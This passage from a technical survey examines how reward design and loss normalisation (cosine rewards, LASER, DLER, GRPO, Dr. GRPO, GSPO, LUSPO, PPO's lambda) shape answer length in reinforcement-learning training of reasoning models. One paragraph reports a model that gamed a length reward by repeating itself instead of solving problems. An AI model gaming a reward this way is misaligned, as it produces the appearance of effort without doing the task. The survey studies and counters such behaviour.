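Xin and colleagues replaced the bonus with a curve that rises and then falls. With $x = T/L$ and a peak at $x = p$, it is

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[8pt] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

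At the default of $p = 0.5$, the reward peaks at 1 for an answer of 1,536 tokens and falls to −1 at the limit. This prevented the surge in cut-off answers. With the peak at the limit, answers again grew towards that length. With $p = 0.1$, answers kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise.

Xin and colleagues combined this curve with a reward for correct formatting and did not check whether the answers were correct. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way averaged 56.8% on three tests, compared with 53.0% after training on correctness. More than half of that difference comes from two more correct answers on AIME's 30 problems. On a model based on Llama 3.1, training on correctness did better, at 38.7% compared with 35.7%. The results suggest, as Xin and colleagues also argue, that a suitable format and length can help a model use abilities it already has,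 but they don't show that length is a reliable substitute for checking the answer.

A policy can also collect a length reward by repeating itself. With enough training on the cosine reward, Yeo and colleagues' model lengthened its answers to difficult questions through repetition instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches. They found that the pressure to lengthen answers was strongest when accuracy was low. This follows from the formula for the expected reward, in which the factor $11q - 10$ is −8.9 at an accuracy of 10% but only −2.3 at 70%.

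To discourage repetition, they gave a reward of −0.05 to every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the answer. Repeating a 200-token passage word for word therefore lowers the reward by 10 points, as much as the worst score for a wrong answer. Because the penalty applies to the repeated tokens, it gives PPO more precise information than a deduction at the end of the answer would. With the penalty, answers were shorter and test results improved.

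The penalty and the final reward also work best with different discount factors. A low discount factor concentrates the repetition penalty on the tokens near the repetition, but a low factor for correctness leaves the early steps of a solution with almost no credit. The researchers therefore gave each kind of reward its own factor, $\gamma_m$, and computed the advantage as

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \sum_m \gamma_m^{\,k}\, r_{m,t+k} - V(s_t)$$

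where $r_{m,t+k}$ is the reward of kind $m$ at a position $k$ tokens later. They compared these combinations:

| $\gamma$ for correctness | $\gamma$ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% |
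| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% |

Discounting the repetition penalty made little consistent difference, but discounting the correctness reward clearly harmed the model. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 1,000 positions before the end receives only 0.00004 of the final reward. The model trained with this setting quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer, and it scored lower on every test than it had before reinforcement learning.

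### Targets that depend on difficulty

All the designs so far need a target length, and a single target rarely suits both easy and hard problems. Liu and colleagues first trained their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a hard limit of 8,192 tokens, scoring cut-off answers as wrong. At the start, more than 45% of the training answers exceeded the limit. The limit reduced the average length on four tests from 10,177 tokens to 2,915 and accuracy from 56.9% to 55.3%. Accuracy fell more on AIME 2024, from 28.9% to 24.8%. Before this training, over 75% of the model's answers to AIME problems were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500.

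Their own method, LASER, lets answers run to 16,384 tokens and adds 0.5 to the reward for a correct answer that stays within a shorter target length. In the example with four answers, a hard limit of 4,000 tokens would give the short correct answer a reward of 1 and the other three 0. LASER with the same target would give the short correct answer 1.5, the long correct answer 1, and both wrong answers 0.

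LASER-D sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. With eight answers per problem, a problem is easy if at least six are correct, medium if three to five are, and hard otherwise. Every 20 steps or so, the program samples answers to about 500 problems and chooses the smallest target $T^*$ for each class that satisfies

$$P(T \le T^*) \cdot m \ge 1$$

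Here $P(T \le T^*)$ is the share of sampled answers that fit within the target, and $m$ is 6 for easy problems, 3 for medium ones and 1 for hard ones. The target must therefore cover about 17% of answers to easy problems, 33% to medium ones and 100% to hard ones. Training pushes for shorter answers mostly on problems the model already tends to solve. Recalculating the targets adds 3.5% to the computation.

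A variant, LASER-DE, also reduces the penalty for wrong answers that exceed the target. Like the cosine reward, it makes a long failure better than a short one. These are the results for representative settings:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Hard limit, 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% | 4,465 |
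| Group comparison, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 54.7% | 3,085 | 28.1% | 5,628 |
| L1-Max, 4,096 | 51.4% | 1,245 | 20.0% | 1,718 |
| LASER, 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 | 31.5% | 6,589 |
| LASER-D, 4,096 | 60.3% | 3,520 | 34.2% | 5,750 |
| LASER-DE, 4,096 | 59.5% | 3,577 | 35.0% | 5,789 |

LASER-D matched LASER's accuracy with about 1,000 fewer tokens, which supports adapting the target to the problem. Some of the gains over the original model could come from reinforcement learning itself, because the original model had not had the additional training on mathematics and the comparison contains no run with the correctness reward alone at full length. On a 32-billion-parameter model, where there was less room to improve, LASER-DE reduced the average length from 6,941 to 4,313 tokens, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.8%.

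### A hard limit with better optimisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) questioned whether the shape of the reward was the main problem. In *DLER*, they went back to a hard limit of 4,000 tokens, with a reward of 0 for any answer that exceeded it. They argue that earlier work lost accuracy because of the training algorithm, not the penalty.

Their first piece of evidence is the variance of the advantages before training. They sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and applied four limits:

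| Length limit | Average variance of the advantages |
|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.29 |
| 12,000 tokens | 0.30 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.40 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that tight limits make GRPO's advantages noisier and more biased, but the rise in variance from 0.29 to 0.40 could mean only that more problems had both right and wrong answers under the tight limit. The 0.40 cannot be an average of raw reward variances, because when rewards are 0 or 1, their variance within a group of 16 cannot exceed about 0.27. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group with both right and wrong answers has a variance of 1, and a group with identical rewards has a variance of 0. If the researchers averaged these variances, the result would be the share of groups with mixed answers.

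Their proof that more variance causes more bias also has a gap. Its last step assumes that one divided by the group's standard deviation tends to grow as the rewards become noisier, but it tends to shrink.

The first remedy nevertheless helped in practice. It still subtracts the group's average reward but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

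GRPO gives a single success among 16 answers an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. The new formula reduces this ratio from 3.9 to 1.9, so one answer that happens to finish within the limit has less influence. On AIME 2024, the new formula improved accuracy by about three points over GRPO at a similar length.

The second remedy, which DAPO also uses, raises PPO's upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. The higher bound lets training reinforce such words when they lead to a correct answer. With the bound at 1.2, the policy's choices became less varied as training went on.

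The third remedy is DAPO's filter, which drops problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong. At the start, nearly half of the problems had no successful answer within 4,000 tokens. Later, about 40% had only successful answers. Without the filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again as the model learned to use the available tokens on harder problems.

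Together, the three changes and the hard limit make up DLER. The final models could write up to about 32,000 tokens in the tests:

| Test | 1.5B, original | 1.5B, DLER | 7B, original | 7B, DLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3%, 5,500 tokens | 87.0%, 1,652 tokens | 93.6%, 3,999 tokens | 94.2%, 1,634 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8%, 16,916 tokens | 34.4%, 3,551 tokens | 55.4%, 13,241 tokens | 55.6%, 3,230 tokens |
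| AMC | 62.0%, 10,967 tokens | 70.5%, 2,537 tokens | 82.9%, 7,461 tokens | 84.4%, 2,512 tokens |
| Minerva | 38.4%, 7,494 tokens | 43.6%, 2,029 tokens | 49.8%, 5,199 tokens | 53.9%, 2,058 tokens |
| Olympiad | 44.1%, 11,620 tokens | 48.3%, 2,563 tokens | 58.2%, 8,837 tokens | 60.5%, 2,592 tokens |

Average length fell by 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one, with no loss of accuracy on any test. With the same optimisation changes, the cosine reward, L1-Max and LASER shifted the balance between accuracy and length, but none was better than the hard limit on both. The hard limit also reduced the compute needed for training, because generation stopped at 4,000 tokens.

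This weakens the case for elaborate length rewards, at least for these two models and their mathematics problems, but the choice of reward still matters. A further version that halves the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually solves shortened the larger model's answers by another 10%, while its AIME accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

Shortening also reduced the variety of the model's answers, which the averages don't show. With one attempt per AIME problem, the original and shortened 7-billion-parameter models were equally accurate. With 16 attempts, the original solved 83.3% of the problems at least once and the shortened model only 75.2%. The shortened model needed 256 attempts to match the original. It still took less time, at 85 seconds per problem compared with 221, because its answers were short and the hardware generated them in parallel. Shortening therefore helps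 if the user can check many answers with little effort, but not if each check takes a lot of effort.

### What shortening costs

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured the cost more systematically. They trained three models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, using several ways of controlling length at different strengths, and compared accuracy across the resulting lengths. The training limit was 16,000 tokens. Their main length penalty, ALP, uses the reward

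$$R = R_{\text{correct}} - \beta\,T \cdot \max\!\left(q, \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $q$ is the share of correct answers to the prompt and $K$ the number of answers. This is a cost per token that rises with the success rate. On a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, each token costs four times as much as on one that it solves 20% of the time.

In many of the comparisons, accuracy was highest at a medium length. The clearest case was AIME 2024, where the 4-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under ALP but only 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens and no length penalty. For the smallest model, the peak remained when Nohara and colleagues gave every method the same training time. It also remained when they doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so cut-off answers don't explain the decline in accuracy at longer lengths.

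They traced it to answers becoming less consistent. As length increased, the model's most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual answers differed from it more often. For example, given ten problems, a policy that writes short answers might always solve six and never solve the rest, so a single answer and a majority vote are both right 60% of the time. A policy that writes long answers might solve eight of the problems in 70% of its attempts and never solve the other two. A single answer is right only 56% of the time, but a majority vote over many answers is right 80% of the time. Whether shortening answers improves accuracy can therefore depend on whether people will use one answer or many.

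Nohara and colleagues also tried a method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the eight shortest, but they could not get it to work. Answers became longer than without it. They suspect this happened because dropping long answers also removes long failures from the update. This explanation agrees with the toy model of stopping, in which long failures raise the stopping probability.

On the hardest mathematics test, AIME 2025, accuracy for two of the three models kept rising across the lengths tested instead of peaking at a medium length. It rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that even the longest answers in their experiment were too short to reach the peak on such problems. Their results support length penalties that are smaller on difficult prompts, but even ALP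 keeps a minimum penalty of $\beta T/K$ on problems that the model never solves.

Nvidia's experiments with a stronger 8-billion-parameter model also suggest that shortening responses may reduce accuracy on difficult problems. DLER, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, reduced the model's average response length from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, sampling noise could account for a drop of this size. The researchers then took the largest 25% of the parameter changes from training, multiplied them by 0.7, and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and averaged 3,237 tokens, so it kept most of the reduction in length without further training.

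## How averaging the loss creates a preference for length

Length rewards are designed to change answer length, but answers can also grow or shrink when the reward depends only on correctness, because of how the training code combines token losses. Answers in a batch differ in length, so the code has to choose what to divide the total loss by. That choice determines how much each token counts, including the token that ends the answer.

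### Three divisors

GRPO averages the loss within each answer and then over the answers. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which divides by a constant $C$, such as the length limit. If $\ell_{k,t}$ is the loss of token $t$ in answer $k$, the group's loss is

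$$\begin{aligned} \text{GRPO:} \quad & \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{T_k} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \ell_{k,t} \\ \text{DAPO:} \quad & \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \ell_{k,t} \\ \text{Dr. GRPO:} \quad & \frac{1}{K C}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \ell_{k,t} \end{aligned}$$

For a group of two answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and a constant of 4,000, the weights are:

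| Divisor | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's length (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All tokens (DAPO) | 0.00091 | 0.00091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| A constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |

With GRPO, both answers have the same total weight, so a token in the short answer counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. With the other two divisors, all tokens count equally, and the long answer has ten times the total weight.

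The absolute size of the weights matters less, because the learning rate can compensate for it. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and only change the size of the gradient. Fatemi and colleagues calculate that removing the length from the denominator makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, but this is true only if no constant replaces it.

DAPO's divisor still depends on the length of the answers, so each token gets less weight on prompts that produce long answers. If the longer answer in the example had 3,000 tokens, the weight of every token in the group would fall from 0.00091 to 0.00032, while a constant divisor would leave it unchanged.

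*DAPO* gives two reasons for weighting tokens equally. When the code averages the loss within each answer, the model learns little from each step of a good long solution. It also receives only a weak penalty for each token of the gibberish and repetition that often fill overlong answers. In DAPO's experiments, this weak penalty led to an unhealthy rise in length and entropy. Weighting tokens equally added only one point on AIME 2024, but it made training more stable.

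Weighting all tokens equally also lets a few long answers dominate an update. In a group with one answer of 20,000 tokens and fifteen answers of 1,000 tokens each, the long answer has 57% of the weight.

### The length reward hidden in GRPO

Dividing an answer's loss by its length $T$ has the same effect as changing the reward, because it changes the factor on each token's term in the policy gradient from the advantage $A$ to $A/T$. If we ignore clipping and take the group's mean and standard deviation as given, GRPO trains the policy as though each answer had received a reward of $A/T$. A right answer with an advantage of +1 then gets a reward of 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, while a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 at 100 tokens and only 0.001 at 1,000.

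This hidden reward can outweigh accuracy. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so the advantages are +1 and −1. One method takes 500 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, and another takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 70% of the time. $A/T$ averages 0.2/500 = 0.0004 for the first method and 0.4/2,000 = 0.0002 for the second, so the update favours the shorter, less accurate method. If both methods succeed only 20% of the time, the averages are −0.0012 and −0.0003, and the update favours the longer method although it is no more accurate.

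The toy model with a constant stopping probability $p$ shows what happens to the EOS token. There, an answer moves the EOS logit by $A(1 - pT)$, and dividing by $T$ changes this to

$$A\left(\frac{1}{T} - p\right)$$

At $p = 0.001$ and $A = 1$, the contributions are:

| $T$ | Without division, $1 - pT$ | With division, $1/T - p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
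| 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |
| 5,000 | −4 | −0.0008 |

Dividing by the length $T$ leaves every sign unchanged but shrinks the contributions of long answers the most. The contributions would otherwise average to zero, because the mean length is $1/p$. After the division, their average is the mean of $1/T$ minus $p$. The mean of $1/T$ is $-p \ln p/(1-p)$, or about 0.0069 at $p = 0.001$, so the average contribution is about 0.0059. Right answers therefore make stopping more likely on average, and wrong answers make it less likely, even if length is unrelated to correctness.

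### When the effects cancel

If length is unrelated to correctness, these pushes cancel on average within a GRPO group, unless the network can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it distinguishes them perfectly, and an update raises the EOS logit by 0.1 in right answers and lowers it by 0.1 in wrong ones. If both averaged 1,000 tokens before, right answers now average 905 and wrong ones 1,105. The overall average rises to 1,055 tokens if a quarter of the answers are right, and falls to 955 if three quarters are. The same divisor can therefore lengthen answers early in training, when most are wrong, and shorten them later, when most are right.

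### What changed under Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics questions, using GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer as the reward rose with both algorithms, but once the reward began to level off, only GRPO's kept growing. On five mathematics tests, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy did not drop.

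"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text. With GRPO, the model's responses grew longer as its accuracy increased, which could suggest that it was learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the loss is averaged, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. At the start of training, most of these are questions the model usually fails, so removing the division could also have reduced the growth in length.

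Open-source implementations of PPO can have the same length bias as GRPO. PPO's published objective adds up the token losses without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, do divide by it. They suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Switching from GRPO to one of these implementations therefore doesn't remove the bias.

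### An objection to the explanation

Fatemi and colleagues reject this explanation of why wrong answers get longer. They point out that a longer answer adds terms to the numerator of GRPO's average as well as increasing the denominator, so a long wrong answer does not simply receive a smaller penalty. This is correct for the total loss, because each answer's loss is $-A$ regardless of its length if the policy has not changed since it generated the answers.

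However, the argument does not hold for the EOS token. In $A(1/T - p)$, the term $-Ap$ comes from all the tokens of the answer, whose number grows with the denominator. The term $A/T$ comes from the EOS token alone. An answer has only one EOS token however long it is, so $A/T$ shrinks as the answer gets longer.

Another of their theorems relies on the same division by length. It compares two correct answers that have the same positive advantage but begin with different tokens. Under similar conditions, the gradient at the first token is stronger for the shorter answer, so training steers the policy towards that answer's opening. If one answer has 500 tokens and the other 2,000, and both first tokens were equally likely, the shorter answer's gradient is roughly four times as strong. This factor is the ratio of the two lengths, and it would disappear if both answers were divided by the same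 constant instead. Fatemi and colleagues therefore use Dr. GRPO's central point about division by length to explain why correct answers get shorter, although they dispute its explanation for long wrong answers.

### Why the bias is stronger in GSPO

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a 2025 successor to GRPO, clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. Its developers wanted more stable training for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. It measures how far the policy has moved on an answer by

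$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

which is the geometric mean of the tokens' probability ratios. The exponent $1/T$ becomes a factor of $1/T$ in the gradient, so GSPO has the same length bias as GRPO.

In February 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues argued in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that clipping makes this bias worse. A right answer stops contributing to the update once $s$ exceeds an upper bound, and a wrong one once $s$ falls below a lower bound. In their experiments, the bounds were 1.0025 and 0.998. The lower bound is closer to 1, so clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, and it removes all of a clipped answer's tokens at once.

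In the stopping model, the advantages of four right and four wrong answers add up to zero, so their average effects on stopping cancel. If clipping removes two wrong answers, the remaining advantages add up to 2, and the expected push on the EOS logit is 2 × 0.0059, or about 0.012 towards stopping. Without the division by $T$, the expected push would be zero even after this clipping, provided that clipping doesn't depend on length.

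The correction, called LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the $1/T$. Liu and colleagues compared it with GSPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model:

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSPO | 11.8% | 11.2% | 2,611 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LUSPO | 14.7% | 13.9% | 3,940 |
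| Qwen3 30B | GSPO | 76.7% | 59.2% | 6,757 |
| Qwen3 30B | LUSPO | 83.6% | 76.3% | 11,014 |

LUSPO keeps the division by the standard deviation, so this test isolates the effect of length better than the Dr. GRPO experiment does. Multiplying by length also makes the loss thousands of times larger, but these experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which largely compensates for changes of scale.

Removing the length divisor had opposite effects in the two projects. Dr. GRPO kept answers shorter than GRPO did, while LUSPO made them 50% to 60% longer than GSPO did. Both results are possible because the divisor favours long wrong answers and short right ones, so the net effect depends on whether wrong or right answers contribute more to the update.

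A third comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Only the loss differed between runs. GRPO lengthened the model's answers, while GSPO shortened them until they collapsed. LUSPO averaged 45.6% on six tests, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO. On DynaMath, however, LUSPO scored 24.6%, below GSPO's 25.9% and GRPO's 26.2%, although the paper's table lists a gain over GSPO.

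When Liu and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the training data, GSPO's answers grew longer instead of collapsing in length. A reward that favours long reasoning can therefore outweigh a loss that favours short correct answers.

### How λ affects length in PPO

The parameter $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage estimate is a second source of length preference. At the last token, the critic's error is $D = R - V(s_T)$, the actual reward minus the predicted one. With $\gamma = 1$, a token $k$ positions earlier receives only $\lambda^k D$, so the error's effect fades towards the start of the answer, as in the summarisation experiments. Tokens far from the end get useful credit only if the critic's predictions change at the right places along the answer.

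Fatemi and colleagues derive what this does to the average loss. The weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ in a long answer, which is 20 at $\lambda = 0.95$. If the critic's prediction changes by at most $\epsilon$ from one token to the next, and the code divides the loss by $T$, their theorem gives

$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto \begin{cases} -\dfrac{D}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right) & \lambda < 1 \\[10pt] -D + O\!\left(\dfrac{\epsilon T}{2}\right) & \lambda = 1 \end{cases}$$

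With $\lambda = 0.95$ and the error term left out, a failed answer with $D = -0.5$ has an average loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. A successful answer with $D = 0.5$ has an average loss of −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.001 at 10,000. PPO minimises the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

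This step needs some care, because the optimiser can't make an answer longer after the policy has sampled it. It can only change the probabilities of its tokens. The toy model fills the gap. If the critic's predictions don't change along the answer, and the code does not divide by $T$, a long answer moves the EOS logit by

$$D\left(1 - p\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k\right) \approx D\left(1 - \frac{p}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

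At $p = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, this is $0.98D$ at any length. At $\lambda = 1$, it is $D(1 - pT)$, which averages to zero. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the credit or blame assigned to the many decisions to continue, but not to the decision to stop. Failures then make stopping less likely and successes make it more likely, even without a length divisor. An accurate critic would prevent this because its value estimate would already reflect the failure before the answer ended, so $D$ would be close to zero.

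### Training on problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues tested the theorem by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, and the context limit was 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as the answers grew longer.

They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss causes the growth. The correlation alone is weaker evidence, because the loss contains $1/T$ and so falls whenever answers get longer, for any reason. The growth itself is more informative because all answers earned the same reward, so the model can't have learned that longer reasoning works better.

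A perfect critic would have predicted −0.5 at every token, making every advantage zero, so the answers should not have grown. Fatemi and colleagues explain that their critic's predictions start near zero and that a penalty for changing them slows their approach to the true value. The predictions therefore stay higher than the reward the policy gets, and $D$ stays negative. GRPO has no critic, so it can't have this error, and answers became shorter in its run on unsolvable problems.

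Based on their theorem and experiments, they recommend a $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 1$, their model needed many more steps to shorten its answers on solvable problems. On four unsolved problems, the returns that served as targets for the critic grew exponentially from about step 100, although every reward was still −0.5. The theorem doesn't account for this growth. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's predictions cancel out of the target and leave only the final reward, so the target should have stayed at −0.5. Additional terms in the reward or a fault in the code could explain the growth.

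### Repairing the critic

Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantages less noisy, but it also keeps the final reward from reaching the early tokens of a long answer. VC-PPO, a 2025 version of PPO designed to prevent a collapse in long reasoning, trains the critic on complete answers before reinforcement learning begins, which removes much of the critic's initial error. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so the final reward reaches every position undiminished, and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

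VAPO, also from 2025, combines this with DAPO. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, list its additions as pretraining for the critic, separate values of $\lambda$, a $\lambda$ that adapts to length, and sampling in groups. The adaptive rule is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights on the final error add up to $\alpha T$, which is 5, 50 and 500 for these three lengths. Setting $\lambda$ this way changes the main term in the theorem by Fatemi and colleagues from $-D/(T(1-\lambda))$ to $-\alpha D$, which doesn't depend on length.

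The rule still doesn't make stopping neutral when the critic is inaccurate. In the toy model, the average push on the EOS logit is about $0.95D$, because the stop token receives the whole error and the average earlier token receives only about 5% of it. Training the critic well addresses the cause more directly, since it reduces $D$.

### Do longer answers show better reasoning?

This question became prominent with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its answers grew longer throughout training as its accuracy rose, and it began to recheck and correct its own work. Many people took the growing length as a sign that it was learning to reason.

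Liu and colleagues found some of this behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. Its answers to 500 mathematics questions already contained phrases such as "wait" and "Aha". R1-Zero's answers included self-reflection more often, but answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Samineni and colleagues go further and attribute the growth in length to how GRPO sets up the problem, in which each state is only the text so far, the reward comes at the end, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. They argue that this makes GRPO equivalent to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with a verifier sorting them into right and wrong. To test this, they replaced GRPO's advantages with equal weights, raising the probability of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones. They still dropped groups whose answers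 were all right or all wrong.

The simpler method often came close to GRPO. On GSM8K, it scored 83.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.4% for GRPO, and 91.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 92.1% for GRPO. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, it scored 65.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

These results suggest that the exact size of GRPO's advantages often matters little. They are weaker evidence that the method is reinforcement learning in name only, because a policy gradient with one positive and one negative reward lowers the probability of the model's own wrong answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do.

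Samineni and colleagues tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers to Countdown separately, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Under GRPO, right answers grew only slightly, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The equal-weight method showed the same pattern. When they trained only on right answers, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length. They conclude that wrong answers caused most of the growth, and attribute this to splitting the advantage equally across tokens, combined with dividing by length.

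The growth in length could also have other causes. As accuracy rises, the problems that the model still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which tend to produce long answers anyway. Training only on right answers doesn't rule this out, because it also changes which problems remain unsolved. The formula for the equal-weight method doesn't divide by length, so if the code follows the formula, the division can't have caused the growth under that method. Giving every token the same advantage doesn't create a length bias in itself either, since without the divisor the contributions $A(1 - pT)$ average to zero in the toy model.

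Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, offer further evidence that right and wrong answers teach different things. They trained two reasoning models on only right answers, only wrong answers or both, and then tested them with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The table shows AIME 2024 accuracy at the longer limit and, in brackets, the loss at the shorter one:

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
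|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.8% (−9.6) | 55.3% (−16.0) |
| Right answers only | 34.0% (−3.8) | 49.2% (−1.3) |
| Wrong answers only | 35.0% (−5.3) | 54.9% (−3.9) |
| Both | 36.4% (−4.3) | 54.4% (−2.8) |

Of the three trained versions, models trained only on wrong answers lost the most when the limit was short, and those trained only on right answers lost the least. The order was the same on AMC 2023. GRPO's length divisor would produce this pattern, though Mu and colleagues attribute it to right answers helping a model fit its training data. They report that their findings hold despite the known length bias.

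The smaller model also gained about six points from training on wrong answers alone, so learning from failure does more than lengthen answers. Both models depended less on long answers after this training. One likely reason is that rollouts were limited to 8,192 tokens, and penalizing failed answers that reach the limit makes a model more likely to stop.

Some long reasoning is unnecessary. Fatemi and colleagues trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Average length on four tests fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a test on science and engineering. On the three mathematics tests, both models lost between one and three points, so some of the tokens they dropped were useful.

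The LUSPO results are the best evidence here that longer answers can be useful. LUSPO removes the length divisor, yet answers became longer than under GSPO and accuracy rose, by 17 points in one case. Under Dr. GRPO, answers also got longer early in training while the reward was rising. In the toy model, a loss without the divisor lengthens answers only if longer ones tend to get higher rewards. Fatemi and colleagues allow that both causes may act together, with failure making answers longer, a longer answer occasionally reaching the right result, and training then reinforcing it.

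Neither view therefore explains all of the growth. Trainers can test how much each explains in their own models by repeating a run with a constant divisor and $\lambda = 1$ or no critic, then comparing right and wrong answers to the same problems. If answers still get longer, longer reasoning is probably earning more reward. If the growth disappears and accuracy stays the same, as in the later part of the Dr. GRPO run, the loss caused most of the extra tokens.

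## Episodes of many turns and tool calls

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and read what they return. After writing a tool call, it emits an EOS token. A program then runs the call and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. EOS therefore ends only a turn. The episode ends when the agent gives a final answer or calls a submit tool, or when the run reaches a turn limit, fills the context window, times out or crashes.

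### Episode, turn and training sample

*AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for agents and distinguishes three units that coincide when a model writes a single answer. An episode is still one complete attempt at a task. A turn is one request to the model and its response. A training sample is a token sequence that the optimiser processes, with a mask showing which tokens count in the loss. An episode can contain many turns and produce one or more samples.

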